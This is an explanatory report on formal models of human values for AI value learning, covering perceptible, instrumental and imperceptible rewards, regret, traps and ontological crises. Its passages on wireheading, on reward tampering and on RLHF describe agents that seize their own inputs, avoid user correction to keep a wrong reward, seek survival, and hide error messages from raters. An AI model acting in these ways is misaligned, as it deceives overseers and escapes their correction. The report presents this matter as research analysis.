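# Formal models of human values for AI: perceptible, instrumental, semi-instrumental, dynamically inconsistent and Knightian rewards

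## What a model of values is and how it is judged

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI that acts on a person's values without anyone writing them down for it. The AI does not know at first what the person (the user) cares about, and has to infer it from choices, answers, instructions or any other available evidence. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the ambitious form, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function (a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers) from human behaviour and then maximises it. An AI that had learnt what people care about could serve those values better than they could themselves, whereas one that only imitated people could at best match them.

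A model of values specifies the type of mathematical object an AI looks for when it learns values, including the object's inputs and outputs. The object could be a function of what the AI sees or of how the world is, and there could be one function for the user's whole life or a new one every morning. Designers have to choose the model before the AI can learn values, and data cannot undo their choice. If an AI searches only among functions of its camera feed, it will learn one of those functions, however much the user tells it.

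The choice even affects whether there is anything to learn. Shah assumed a single utility function that can depend on the past. A commenter objected that a person with different life experiences would have ended up with different values, so there was no complete and consistent function to find. Shah replied that anyone who believes this should give up on every design in which an AI optimises expected utility, not only on ambitious value learning. That seems right if values have to be modelled as one fixed function, but it is less clear if the model can be a different function at each moment or a set of functions.

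### The basic terms, in a greenhouse

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts and learns from what happens. Suppose an AI tends the user's greenhouse. Each morning it gives the plants either red feed or blue feed, and in the evening a camera shows whether the leaves are green or yellow. One feed suits the plants and the other turns their leaves yellow by evening, but the AI does not know which is which. The user likes green leaves, so a green day is worth 1 and a yellow day 0.

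Giving red feed is an **action**, and "yellow" is an **observation**. A **history** is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as "red, yellow, blue, green" after two days. A **policy** is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. One sensible policy starts with red, then repeats yesterday's feed if the leaves were green and switches if they were yellow. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines an **environment** as a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each observation.

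A **Markov decision process (MDP)** is an environment with states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A designer specifies an MDP by listing the states, the actions, the probability of each transition, the reward in each state and a discount factor, explained below. The tutorial proves that every environment is an MDP if whole histories count as states. So the substantive assumption in an MDP model is that a short list of states is enough, as "green" and "yellow" are for the greenhouse.

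Now suppose the roots can rot while the leaves stay green. The roots are part of the state, but the camera does not show them. This is a **partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)**, in which the AI receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version with finite sets of states, actions and observations, a table of probabilities for the next state and observation, and a reward between 0 and 1 for every state. In the classical POMDP, the AI perceives its reward at each step, but Kosoy drops that requirement. The model can then represent a user who cares about the roots and not the leaves, though the AI may no longer know how well it is doing.

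The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward *t* days away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.99, a green day a week from now counts for about 0.93, and one a year from now for less than 0.03. The value of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, multiplied by (1 − γ) so that an endless run of green days has a value of 1. The horizon, roughly the number of days that matter, is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example.

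**Regret** is how much less the AI scores than a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. In the greenhouse, the reference agent always scores 1. If red is the right feed, the policy that starts with red and switches after a yellow day also scores 1, so its regret is zero. If blue is right, the policy loses the first day, and its regret is 1 − γ, or 0.01. **Bayesian regret** is the average regret over a prior, the probabilities the AI gives to the possible environments beforehand. At even odds it is 0.005. Both numbers shrink to zero as γ approaches 1, because one bad day matters less over a longer horizon. This pair of environments is therefore **learnable**, meaning that some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class.

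The problem is no longer learnable if the wrong feed kills the plants, so that the leaves stay yellow for ever. A wrong choice on the first morning can then never be corrected. If a policy starts with red with probability *p*, its regret is at least *p* when blue was right and at least 1 − *p* when red was right, so at even odds its Bayesian regret is at least one half for every γ. Dead plants are a **trap**, a situation that the AI can enter but never leave, with a permanent loss of value. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same point with a first move that leads to Heaven in one environment and to Hell in another, and acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do where traps may exist. (Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of learning with sets of probability distributions in place of single ones.) This is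 a large gap because the real world is full of traps, the most obvious being death.

Regret also depends on what counts as the unknown truth. In a variant with one greenhouse instead of the two deadly ones, a fair coin on the first morning decides which feed kills. The reference agent knows that the coin is fair but not how it will land, so it too can expect only one half. An AI that picks red and sticks with it now has zero regret, yet the plants die exactly as often as before. Low regret means only that the AI would have done little better had it known the environment, not that it did well.

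### Five candidates

The five models of values this report focuses on come from one sentence in Kosoy's 2019 forum note on Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, her scheme for an AI that learns values by asking the user formal questions. The questions refer to a mathematical model of the world, which has to contain the user's values in some form. Kosoy named five possible forms: perceptible, instrumental, semi-instrumental, dynamically inconsistent and Knightian rewards. She ended the list with "etc.", so she did not mean it to be complete, and she did not define its items there. Her longer post on imperceptible rewards defines the instrumental and semi-instrumental kinds and proves theorems about them.

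The list is the work of one researcher, Kosoy, who published it on alignment research forums and not in a journal, and who called her search of the earlier literature "very cursory". It carries more weight because researchers in economics and machine learning reached parts of it separately. Economists have long studied people who rank the same futures differently on different dates, and choices where nobody can give the odds. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) notes that her rule for updating set-valued beliefs is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described. In machine learning, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) surveys reward machines, which let a reward depend on the order of events, and interval-valued utilities, which suit people who cannot rank every pair of options. *The Theoretical Reward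 Learning Research Agenda* (Skalse, 2025) sets out a programme, begun during a doctorate at Oxford, to give reward learning a theoretical foundation.

In the table below, *h* is the history and μ is the instrumental state, which describes the environment only by the observations it would produce under every possible course of action. Healthy roots and rotten roots are different instrumental states because digging up a plant would show which it has. Two conditions of the greenhouse are the same instrumental state if no test, now or later, could distinguish them.

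| Model | Input and output | An everyday value that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptible reward | R(*h*): a history goes in, a number comes out | Enjoying the sound of a piano |
| Instrumental reward | R(μ): an instrumental state goes in, a number comes out | Wanting children in a distant country to be free of malaria, whether or not news of them arrives |
| Semi-instrumental reward | R(*h*, μ): a history and an instrumental state go in, a number comes out | Wanting a friend to have what one promised them |
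| Dynamically inconsistent reward | One reward function for each state or history; each gives a number | Wanting at night to get up at six, and at six to stay in bed |
| Knightian reward | A set of reward functions with no probabilities over them; each gives a number | Not wanting to hurt insects, with no idea what odds to put on their feeling pain |

The promise needs both inputs because it was made in the past, and the friend's present situation does not determine what it was. The sleeper needs more than one function because the sleeper ranks the same morning in two different ways, depending on when one asks. For the insects, a designer could require the user to give odds and use them to average the functions into one. The Knightian model is for a user who has no odds to give. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who separated risks with known odds from uncertainty without them.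 Its mathematics resembles that of credal sets, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines as closed, convex sets of probability distributions.

### The word "instrumental"

"Instrumental" has a different meaning in "instrumental reward function" than in most writing on AI, where an instrumental goal is a means to an end.

The clash of terms is unfortunate because the ordinary sense is important in value learning. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice fits two explanations. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

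Marklund and colleagues give an example of how bad it can be to get this wrong. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M, then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps heading for the goal needs about 102 steps for each round trip and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose a learned reward function is wrong only about the intermediate state, which it assigns M/20 = 5 because people value being there on the way to somewhere better. Under that function, the round trip averages about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state averages 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues also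 prove that a standard method of learning rewards from human comparisons produces this kind of error when people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it.

An instrumental reward function in Kosoy's sense is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. "Affine" means that an even chance of two states is worth the average of the two. Such a function can represent something a person wants for its own sake, such as children being free of malaria. It may help to think of measuring instruments rather than means, since some experiment must be able to bear on the value. Kosoy uses "instrumental" in both senses, sometimes in the same place. In her post on imperceptible rewards, she also calls survival a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning one that is useful for almost any purpose. A designer can choose the right type of function and still fit the wrong function,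 so the mistake about Alice's vegetables can happen under all five models.

### Three tests

**Can the model express the value?** The tutorial on reinforcement learning assumes a reward that depends only on the history. A commenter pointed out that this probably leaves out most humans, "who don't stop caring about their children when blindfolded". The objection is to the type of function, so no amount of data would answer it.

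A model of values can also express too much, and to be useful it has to rule something out. Kosoy observes that for any policy there is arguably a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. If a model allows such functions, a user who keeps walking into walls may value doing so, and their behaviour alone can never show otherwise.

Researchers disagree about how much a model of values should express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single reward function may fail to capture even one person's values, because people hold values they cannot trade off against each other, and they build their preferences out of reasons as they go. They want AI systems to follow norms suited to their roles instead. Kosoy defends expected utility. She attributes most irrational behaviour to limited computation, limited information or noise, and her evidence is that people recognise the behaviour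 as irrational and change it once they learn about it. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic mistakes but less so for the sleeper at six in the morning, who may know about the inconsistency and still want to stay in bed.

**Can the AI learn it?** This is learnability again, except that the reward may be unknown as well as the environment. Kosoy wants guarantees of learnability because designers who expect an AI to learn human values need to know that it will get enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves that if a countable class of environments is learnable, then an AI that maximises expected value will learn it from any prior that gives every environment in the class nonzero probability. So if that AI fails, no policy would have succeeded, and the designers have to assume more about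 the world or choose a different model of values.

**What are the downsides of learning?** In the greenhouse, the AI can learn about the roots by digging up a plant, which harms the plant. It can also ask the user, which takes up the user's time. Regret measures these downsides in the same units as the benefits, so a designer can judge whether the knowledge was worth having.

Accuracy on the data is a poor measure of how good a learned reward function is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a reward function can have low error on the data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising the policy takes the AI into situations that were rare in the data. Suppose a reward function is right about every ordinary day in the greenhouse but badly overrates one odd arrangement of the heaters. Its error on data from ordinary days will be low,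 but an AI that maximises it will arrange the heaters that way.

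## Perceptible rewards: values computed from what the AI observes

A perceptible reward R(*h*) depends only on the history *h*, so the AI can always compute it. For example, the greenhouse reward is 1 for a green day and 0 for a yellow one.

Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler arrangement, a **reward channel**. Each observation has two parts, such as a picture and a number, and the number is the reward. This is the special case in which R(*h*) is the last number in *h*. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner, has a reward channel, though some variants use more general utilities. AIXI assigns every computable environment a prior probability, with higher probabilities for simpler environments, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a limiting case because any problem it has with a reward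 channel can't be fixed by adding intelligence.

### What a reward on the latest step can express

A reward is **Markov** if it depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and perhaps the next state), whereas a history-based reward can depend on everything that has happened. Markov rewards are standard because there are so many possible histories. Each day in the greenhouse has four possibilities (two feeds times two leaf colours), so after 30 days there are 4³⁰ histories, more than a billion billion.

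Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks a Markov reward can capture. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found a task in a small environment that no Markov reward captures.

The paper's main example translates to a greenhouse with two beds, which the AI feeds in turn, one per day. The user wants to compare a red feed with a blue one, so one bed should always get red and the other always blue, but it doesn't matter which bed gets which. The state is the bed in front of the AI. Let red and blue earn rewards *a* and *b* at the first bed, and *c* and *d* at the second.

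| First bed | Second bed | Reward over two days | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Blue | *a* + γ*d* | Yes |
| Blue | Red | *b* + γ*c* | Yes |
| Red | Red | *a* + γ*c* | No |
| Blue | Blue | *b* + γ*d* | No |

The two acceptable rows add up to *a* + *b* + γ(*c* + *d*), and so do the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Later days only repeat the pattern. A history-based reward can rank the acceptable policies higher by rewarding the AI for using a different feed from yesterday's. A Markov reward can do the same if the designer adds yesterday's feed to the state. The limitation therefore depends on the list of states as well as the kind of reward.

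Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every environment some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task in a known finite environment, or determines that none exists. But in value learning the environment is usually unknown, and they prove that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

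### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's **reward hypothesis** is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true. They state five axioms about preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories.

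- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
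- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility *u* for every history. The reward for a new step is then the amount by which it raises *u*. This reward is perceptible, but it may depend on the entire past. All five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward *r*, with *u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) for a step *t* and a history *h*. The two-bed task violates the fifth axiom. Blue is better than red after red but worse than red after blue, so γ would have to be negative for one of the two colors.

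Ordinary goals can break the other axioms too. Bowling and colleagues show that independence fails when someone wants as much as possible of one thing subject to a limit on the average of another. Suppose the greenhouse may use at most 10 litres of water on average. Plan A yields 5 baskets of tomatoes for 10 litres, and plan B yields 9 baskets for 12 litres. B exceeds the limit, so the user prefers A. But if a coin flip decides whether to carry out the chosen plan or do nothing, both options are within the limit, and the user prefers B because it yields 4.5 baskets on average against A's 2.5. Completeness and continuity are also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward function rules out values that a person can't compare or trade off, which are the values Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about.

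### Why perceptible rewards are easy to learn from

With a perceptible reward, the AI observes at every step how well it is doing. Suppose one feed produces green leaves on 80% of days and the other on 50%. After 100 days of each, the average rewards have standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.05, so the gap of 0.3 is obvious. The AI can learn this without disturbing the plants or the user.

The reward function can also be unknown at first. If the user types in a score every evening, the score is part of the observation, and the AI can learn to predict it the same way it learns to predict the colour of the leaves. Learning the reward and learning the environment become one problem, and the standard regret guarantees apply to it (with the usual exception for traps). This is a big advantage that none of the other four models has to the same degree.

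### Values about things nobody sees

Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If the donation works, Alice probably won't see the result when it happens and may never see it. She values that person's survival, which a function of her observations can't represent.

Bowling and colleagues do not answer this objection, because they assume that goals are preferences between histories. They extend the theorem to a designer who sees more than the AI does, but the preferences are then about the designer's observations, so the extension does not help Alice. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis "axiomatically settled", which is true for people who care only about what they or their instruments record.

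Kosoy partly solves this problem by defining an effective reward, which is the expected value of the true reward given the history so far. It is perceptible because the AI can compute it from the history and its prior. Every policy has the same expected utility under the effective reward as under the true reward, so an AI that maximises the effective reward will act as well for Alice as one that maximises the expected true reward, including by investigating charities when that is worthwhile.

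But the effective reward distorts regret. Suppose the AI must give Alice's money to one of two charities, only one of which delivers its mosquito nets. Each is equally likely to be the one that delivers, and the AI never finds out which it is. If a delivery is worth 1, the effective reward is one half for either choice, so the AI appears to have no regret. A reference agent that knew the right charity would have earned 1, so the true Bayesian regret is one half. The effective reward also tends to be a more complicated function, which can be harder to compute with. It also depends on the AI's prior, so two AIs with different beliefs about the charities would have different reward functions for Alice even if her values were the same.

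### Controlling the observations

An AI that receives a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows green leaves could get that reward by taping a photograph of green leaves over the lens. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility for agents modelled on AIXI. They gave the agents a **delusion box**, a device that lets an agent replace its inputs with anything it likes. A reinforcement learner has every reason to use the box, because its utility depends only on its inputs.

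Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which sought reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. They conclude that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once the box supplies the maximum reward forever, the agent can lose reward only if someone switches it off. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, because it can learn nothing from a box full of inputs it chose itself.

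In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function's inputs from tampering with the function itself. Their test case is a small grid in which the AI should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area.

In the version with a tamperable reward function, the program starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. The user corrects it when the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the reward settings by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. One fix is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. This works only if the agent also ignores how a changed function would affect its future actions. An agent that considers this effect avoids the user to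 prevent the correction, and gathers rocks.

Another fix is to treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent then goes to the user as soon as possible. But designers have to specify how the evidence relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't check this from its own data. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking evidence might interrogate the user by force.

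In the version with tamperable inputs, the AI sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. A history-based reward can prevent this, for example by rewarding the AI only if it steps up, steps right and stops, which are the moves that bring in the real diamond. Because a history-based reward can make any policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. This is little use in practice, since a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

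Bill Hibbard's more practical proposal is to have the reward function score the AI's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of the picture. An AI that has covered its own lens can still infer that the diamonds haven't moved, so covering the lens gains it nothing. For this to work, the reward function must read the AI's beliefs correctly, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and the AI must have an accurate model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says that an agent without such a model would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

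Beliefs contain no more information than the history they come from, as Everitt and colleagues note, so a reward on beliefs is still a perceptible reward. The delusion box is therefore an objection only to perceptible rewards computed from the latest picture alone. The history includes the taping as well as the fake diamonds, and a good enough R would depend on both. But to write that R, a designer has to specify what each history implies about the real diamonds. That more or less defines a value on the world, and the perceptible reward is just the AI's estimate of that value.

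### When human raters see only part of what happened

A similar problem affects how developers train language models today. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the AI learns to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the AI sees everything but the raters do not. For example, a coding assistant may run many commands while the rater sees only a log of them.

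In their model, the rater has beliefs about what happened given the log, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under those beliefs. If the log is a deterministic function of what happened, standard RLHF learns how good each outcome looks to the rater. Write J for a policy's true expected value and J_obs for how good it looks on average. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. It follows that

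J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first case **deceptive inflation**, where a policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. They call the second **overjustification**, where a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a student might spend an entire hour-long meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

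An assistant that installs software and can hide error messages illustrates deceptive inflation. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and not trying 0. Installing openly has an expected value of 0.5, and installing with errors hidden has an expected value of 0. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, so an empty log looks worth −0.4. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.8 (half of 2 plus half of −0.4), which is more than installing openly, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. With these numbers, installing openly would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

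Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning program what the rater can see and believes is sometimes enough to solve this. In general, the rater's choices determine the value of outcomes only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", meaning the changes in value that cancel out under every belief the rater might form. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The choices therefore determine only an average of the two values, and a function that gives an enormous reward to success with errors hidden fits the data perfectly, no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected.

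Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four settings across two toy problems. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy every time, while the version given the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three settings, one of them by luck. If there is no ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down than a simulated rater's.

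*RLHS* (2025) extends the analysis beyond missing observations. It argues that raters also misjudge what will happen next, and proposes collecting their feedback after a simulation of the consequences. For cases where the rater understands the visible evidence as well as the AI does, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the rater saw. Otherwise the reward model may learn to attribute the rater's judgement to hidden events, when the rater based it on the log. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result of Lang and colleagues to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time to check everything the agents did. Even if the full log is available, an evaluator who reads only a summary is in the same position as one who never had it.

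## Imperceptible rewards: why a reward on hidden states may be impossible to learn

Alice wants a stranger to survive malaria. A reward on observations can't represent this preference. The obvious fix is to define the reward on the hidden state *s* of a POMDP, so that R(*s*) is 1 if the stranger is alive and 0 if not. An AI with this reward gains nothing by taping a photograph over its camera, since the photograph doesn't change whether the stranger is alive.

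The AI may be unable to learn how to earn a reward that depends on hidden states. Kosoy gives a small example in which this happens even though the AI knows the function R and can't make an irreversible mistake.

### Two hypotheses that no experiment can separate

The AI starts in state s₀, which is worth ½. Every later step takes it to either s₊, worth 1, or s₋, worth 0. It has two actions, a₊ and a₋, but doesn't know which leads to which state. The two hypotheses are T₊ and T₋.

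| Action | Next state if T₊ is true | Next state if T₋ is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₊ | s₊ (worth 1) | s₋ (worth 0) |
| a₋ | s₋ (worth 0) | s₊ (worth 1) |

The table applies from every state, so there are no traps. A wrong choice wastes one step, and the AI can then choose again. But there is only one possible observation, which the AI receives at every step, so its history is just a list of its own actions.

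With γ = 0.9, an AI that knew the right hypothesis would earn ½ at the start and 1 at every later step, for a discounted sum of 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5. An AI that gives the two hypotheses even odds expects only ½ at each step. If it chooses a₊ with probability *p*, the step earns *p* on average under T₊ and 1 − *p* under T₋, and the average of the two is ½ for any *p*. Every policy therefore has an expected sum of 5.

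Multiplying these sums by 1 − γ, as in the greenhouse, gives 0.95 and 0.5, so the Bayesian regret is 0.45. In general, the regret is γ/2, which rises towards one half as the horizon gets longer. In the greenhouse with two feeds, a longer horizon made the regret vanish because the AI made its mistake once and then corrected it, but here the AI can repeat the same mistake for ever without finding out.

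The example doesn't depend on the AI knowing the rewards but not the transitions. Swapping the names of s₊ and s₋ in the second hypothesis gives the two hypotheses the same transitions and opposite rewards. The example then describes an AI that knows exactly what its actions do but can't learn which result the user wants.

### What the effective reward hides

The effective reward, which came up with Alice's two charities, looks like a way out. Its formula is

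ER(*h*) = E[R(*s*) | *h*].

The expectation is over both the hypotheses and the hidden states. The average of these estimates over all histories is the ordinary average of R, so the effective reward preserves the expected utility of every policy, but it doesn't preserve regret.

In Kosoy's example, the effective reward is ½ after every history. Every policy scores 5, and so does the reference agent, so the regret appears to be zero when it is actually 4.5. Under the true reward, the reference agent knows the right hypothesis and can act on it. Under the effective reward, it knows which observations each action will produce, but its reward is still averaged over both hypotheses, so knowing the right one doesn't increase its score. Kosoy's regret analysis therefore has to use the true reward.

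The example becomes learnable if we add a lamp that is green 80% of the time in s₊ and 20% of the time in s₋. If the AI takes a₊ and the lamp is green, the odds on T₊ become 4 to 1 and the effective reward is 0.8. If this happens again, the odds become 16 to 1 and the effective reward is about 0.94. The AI soon knows which action to take, and its regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A lamp that matched the state only 51% of the time would also be enough, but the AI would need far longer to learn.

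### Unseen and unobservable rewards

The AI never sees its reward directly in either version, but in the version with the lamp it can still learn about the reward. A reward is **unobservable** if no experiment could give the AI any information about it. Kosoy contrasts people in Africa, whose existence and well-being someone can measure, with a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves exactly the same whether or not the monster exists. A reward for the monster's welfare would be unobservable, unlike Alice's reward, which the AI just can't see directly.

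Whether a reward is observable depends on what the AI can do and see. An AI that can only feed plants and look at leaves can't investigate malaria in another country any more than it can investigate the monster. If its designers let it read field reports from a charity, a reward based on malaria becomes observable.

Bayes' rule implies that experience can't teach an AI about an unobservable reward. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Two hypotheses that differ only in an unobservable reward assign the same probability to every history, whatever the AI does, so their odds never change. If the designers start the AI at 70 to 30 in favour of T₊, the odds will stay there and it will always choose a₊. If T₋ is true, it will earn 0 at every step after the first.

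Yet people do seem to care about things they can never check. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. We can hope that this person has a happy life even if we never find out. People also want their friends to be happy, not just to smile, and they write wills although they won't be alive to see them carried out.

These cases differ in whether the reward could ever be observed. A search might find the missing person, so that reward may only be unobserved so far. Philosophers have long disputed whether any experiment could establish how another person feels. The will is the clearest case of an unobservable reward, at least for the person who writes it, because they die before the house changes hands.

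In a similar example from Kosoy, a bodyguard robot can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. A designer can represent this with many "dead" states that all produce the same blank observation but have different rewards, depending on what happens to the client. The robot may then correctly decide to sacrifice itself. However, no observation could correct a mistaken belief about those rewards, and Kosoy acknowledges that this solution gives up learnability and regret analysis.

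A model that excludes all unobservable rewards probably leaves out something people value. But the fact that people value something doesn't give the AI evidence about it, so the AI would have to get its information from somewhere other than its own experience, such as the designers' prior or the user's testimony.

### Ontological crises

A reward on hidden states has another weakness, which would remain even if the AI could see everything. States belong to a model of the world, and the AI may replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what then happens to the AI's goal. An **ontology** is a model of what the world contains, and an **ontological crisis** occurs when a goal that made sense in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. For example, suppose an AI has to keep a region of space at a certain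 temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it no longer has a rule for evaluating states.

A reward defined on observations avoids the crisis, since a new theory of physics doesn't change the AI's possible sensor readings. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the AI may try to manipulate.

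De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility under that distribution.

The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. He also introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and tests how well each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there, and translates the result back. One then does the same starting from the old model, and also checks that the two models agree about what the sensors will show. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total error. (De Blanc measures error by the Kullback–Leibler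 divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation to the first.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several different solutions. The table gives the best one, rounded. The last column shows the same map applied to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing on the third of the four squares.

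| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as almost anyone would want, but the other goal, square 3, is ambiguous. In the short corridor, square 3 is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the long corridor these are different squares, and the agent follows the map to new square 4, one step from the right end. A user who had counted from the left wanted new square 3. The correct choice depends on why the user wanted the original square, and the two models don't contain that information.

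De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers only models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't solve the problem in Kosoy's example. T₊ and T₋ are the same model with two states renamed, so the map would match the state that a₊ reaches in one with the state that a₊ reaches in the other. An AI that switched from T₊ to T₋ would therefore keep choosing a₊.

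### The pointers problem

An ontological crisis involves one agent changing its model, whereas value learning involves two models from the start, the user's and the AI's. Wentworth treats the user as an ideal Bayesian who maximises expected utility and whose model of the world consists of variables that influence one another. Most of these are **latent variables**, which the user infers but does not observe. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. The user's values are about these things as they really are, not the user's estimates of them. The **pointers problem** is to determine which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the user's latent variables, if any do.

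Suppose a gardener wants the soil in her greenhouse to be "rested". The AI's model has variables for nitrogen, moisture and fungal spores, but none for rest. In an ordinary garden, all three change when soil lies fallow for a year, so it hardly matters which of them "rested" refers to. It matters once the AI can add nitrogen overnight, because it can then change one without the others. If the gardener believes that soil has a spirit that needs sleep, "rested" may not refer to anything. Wentworth's own example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

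The AI can't avoid the problem by adopting the user's model, because its predictions would then be as bad as the user's. But if it uses its own model, the variables the user cares about may not be defined in it.

The AI also can't simply learn from the user's judgements. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI may learn that they object to mass graves appearing in the news, rather than to the graves themselves. It could ask them to rank its possible actions instead, but then they would have to predict the effects of each action, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

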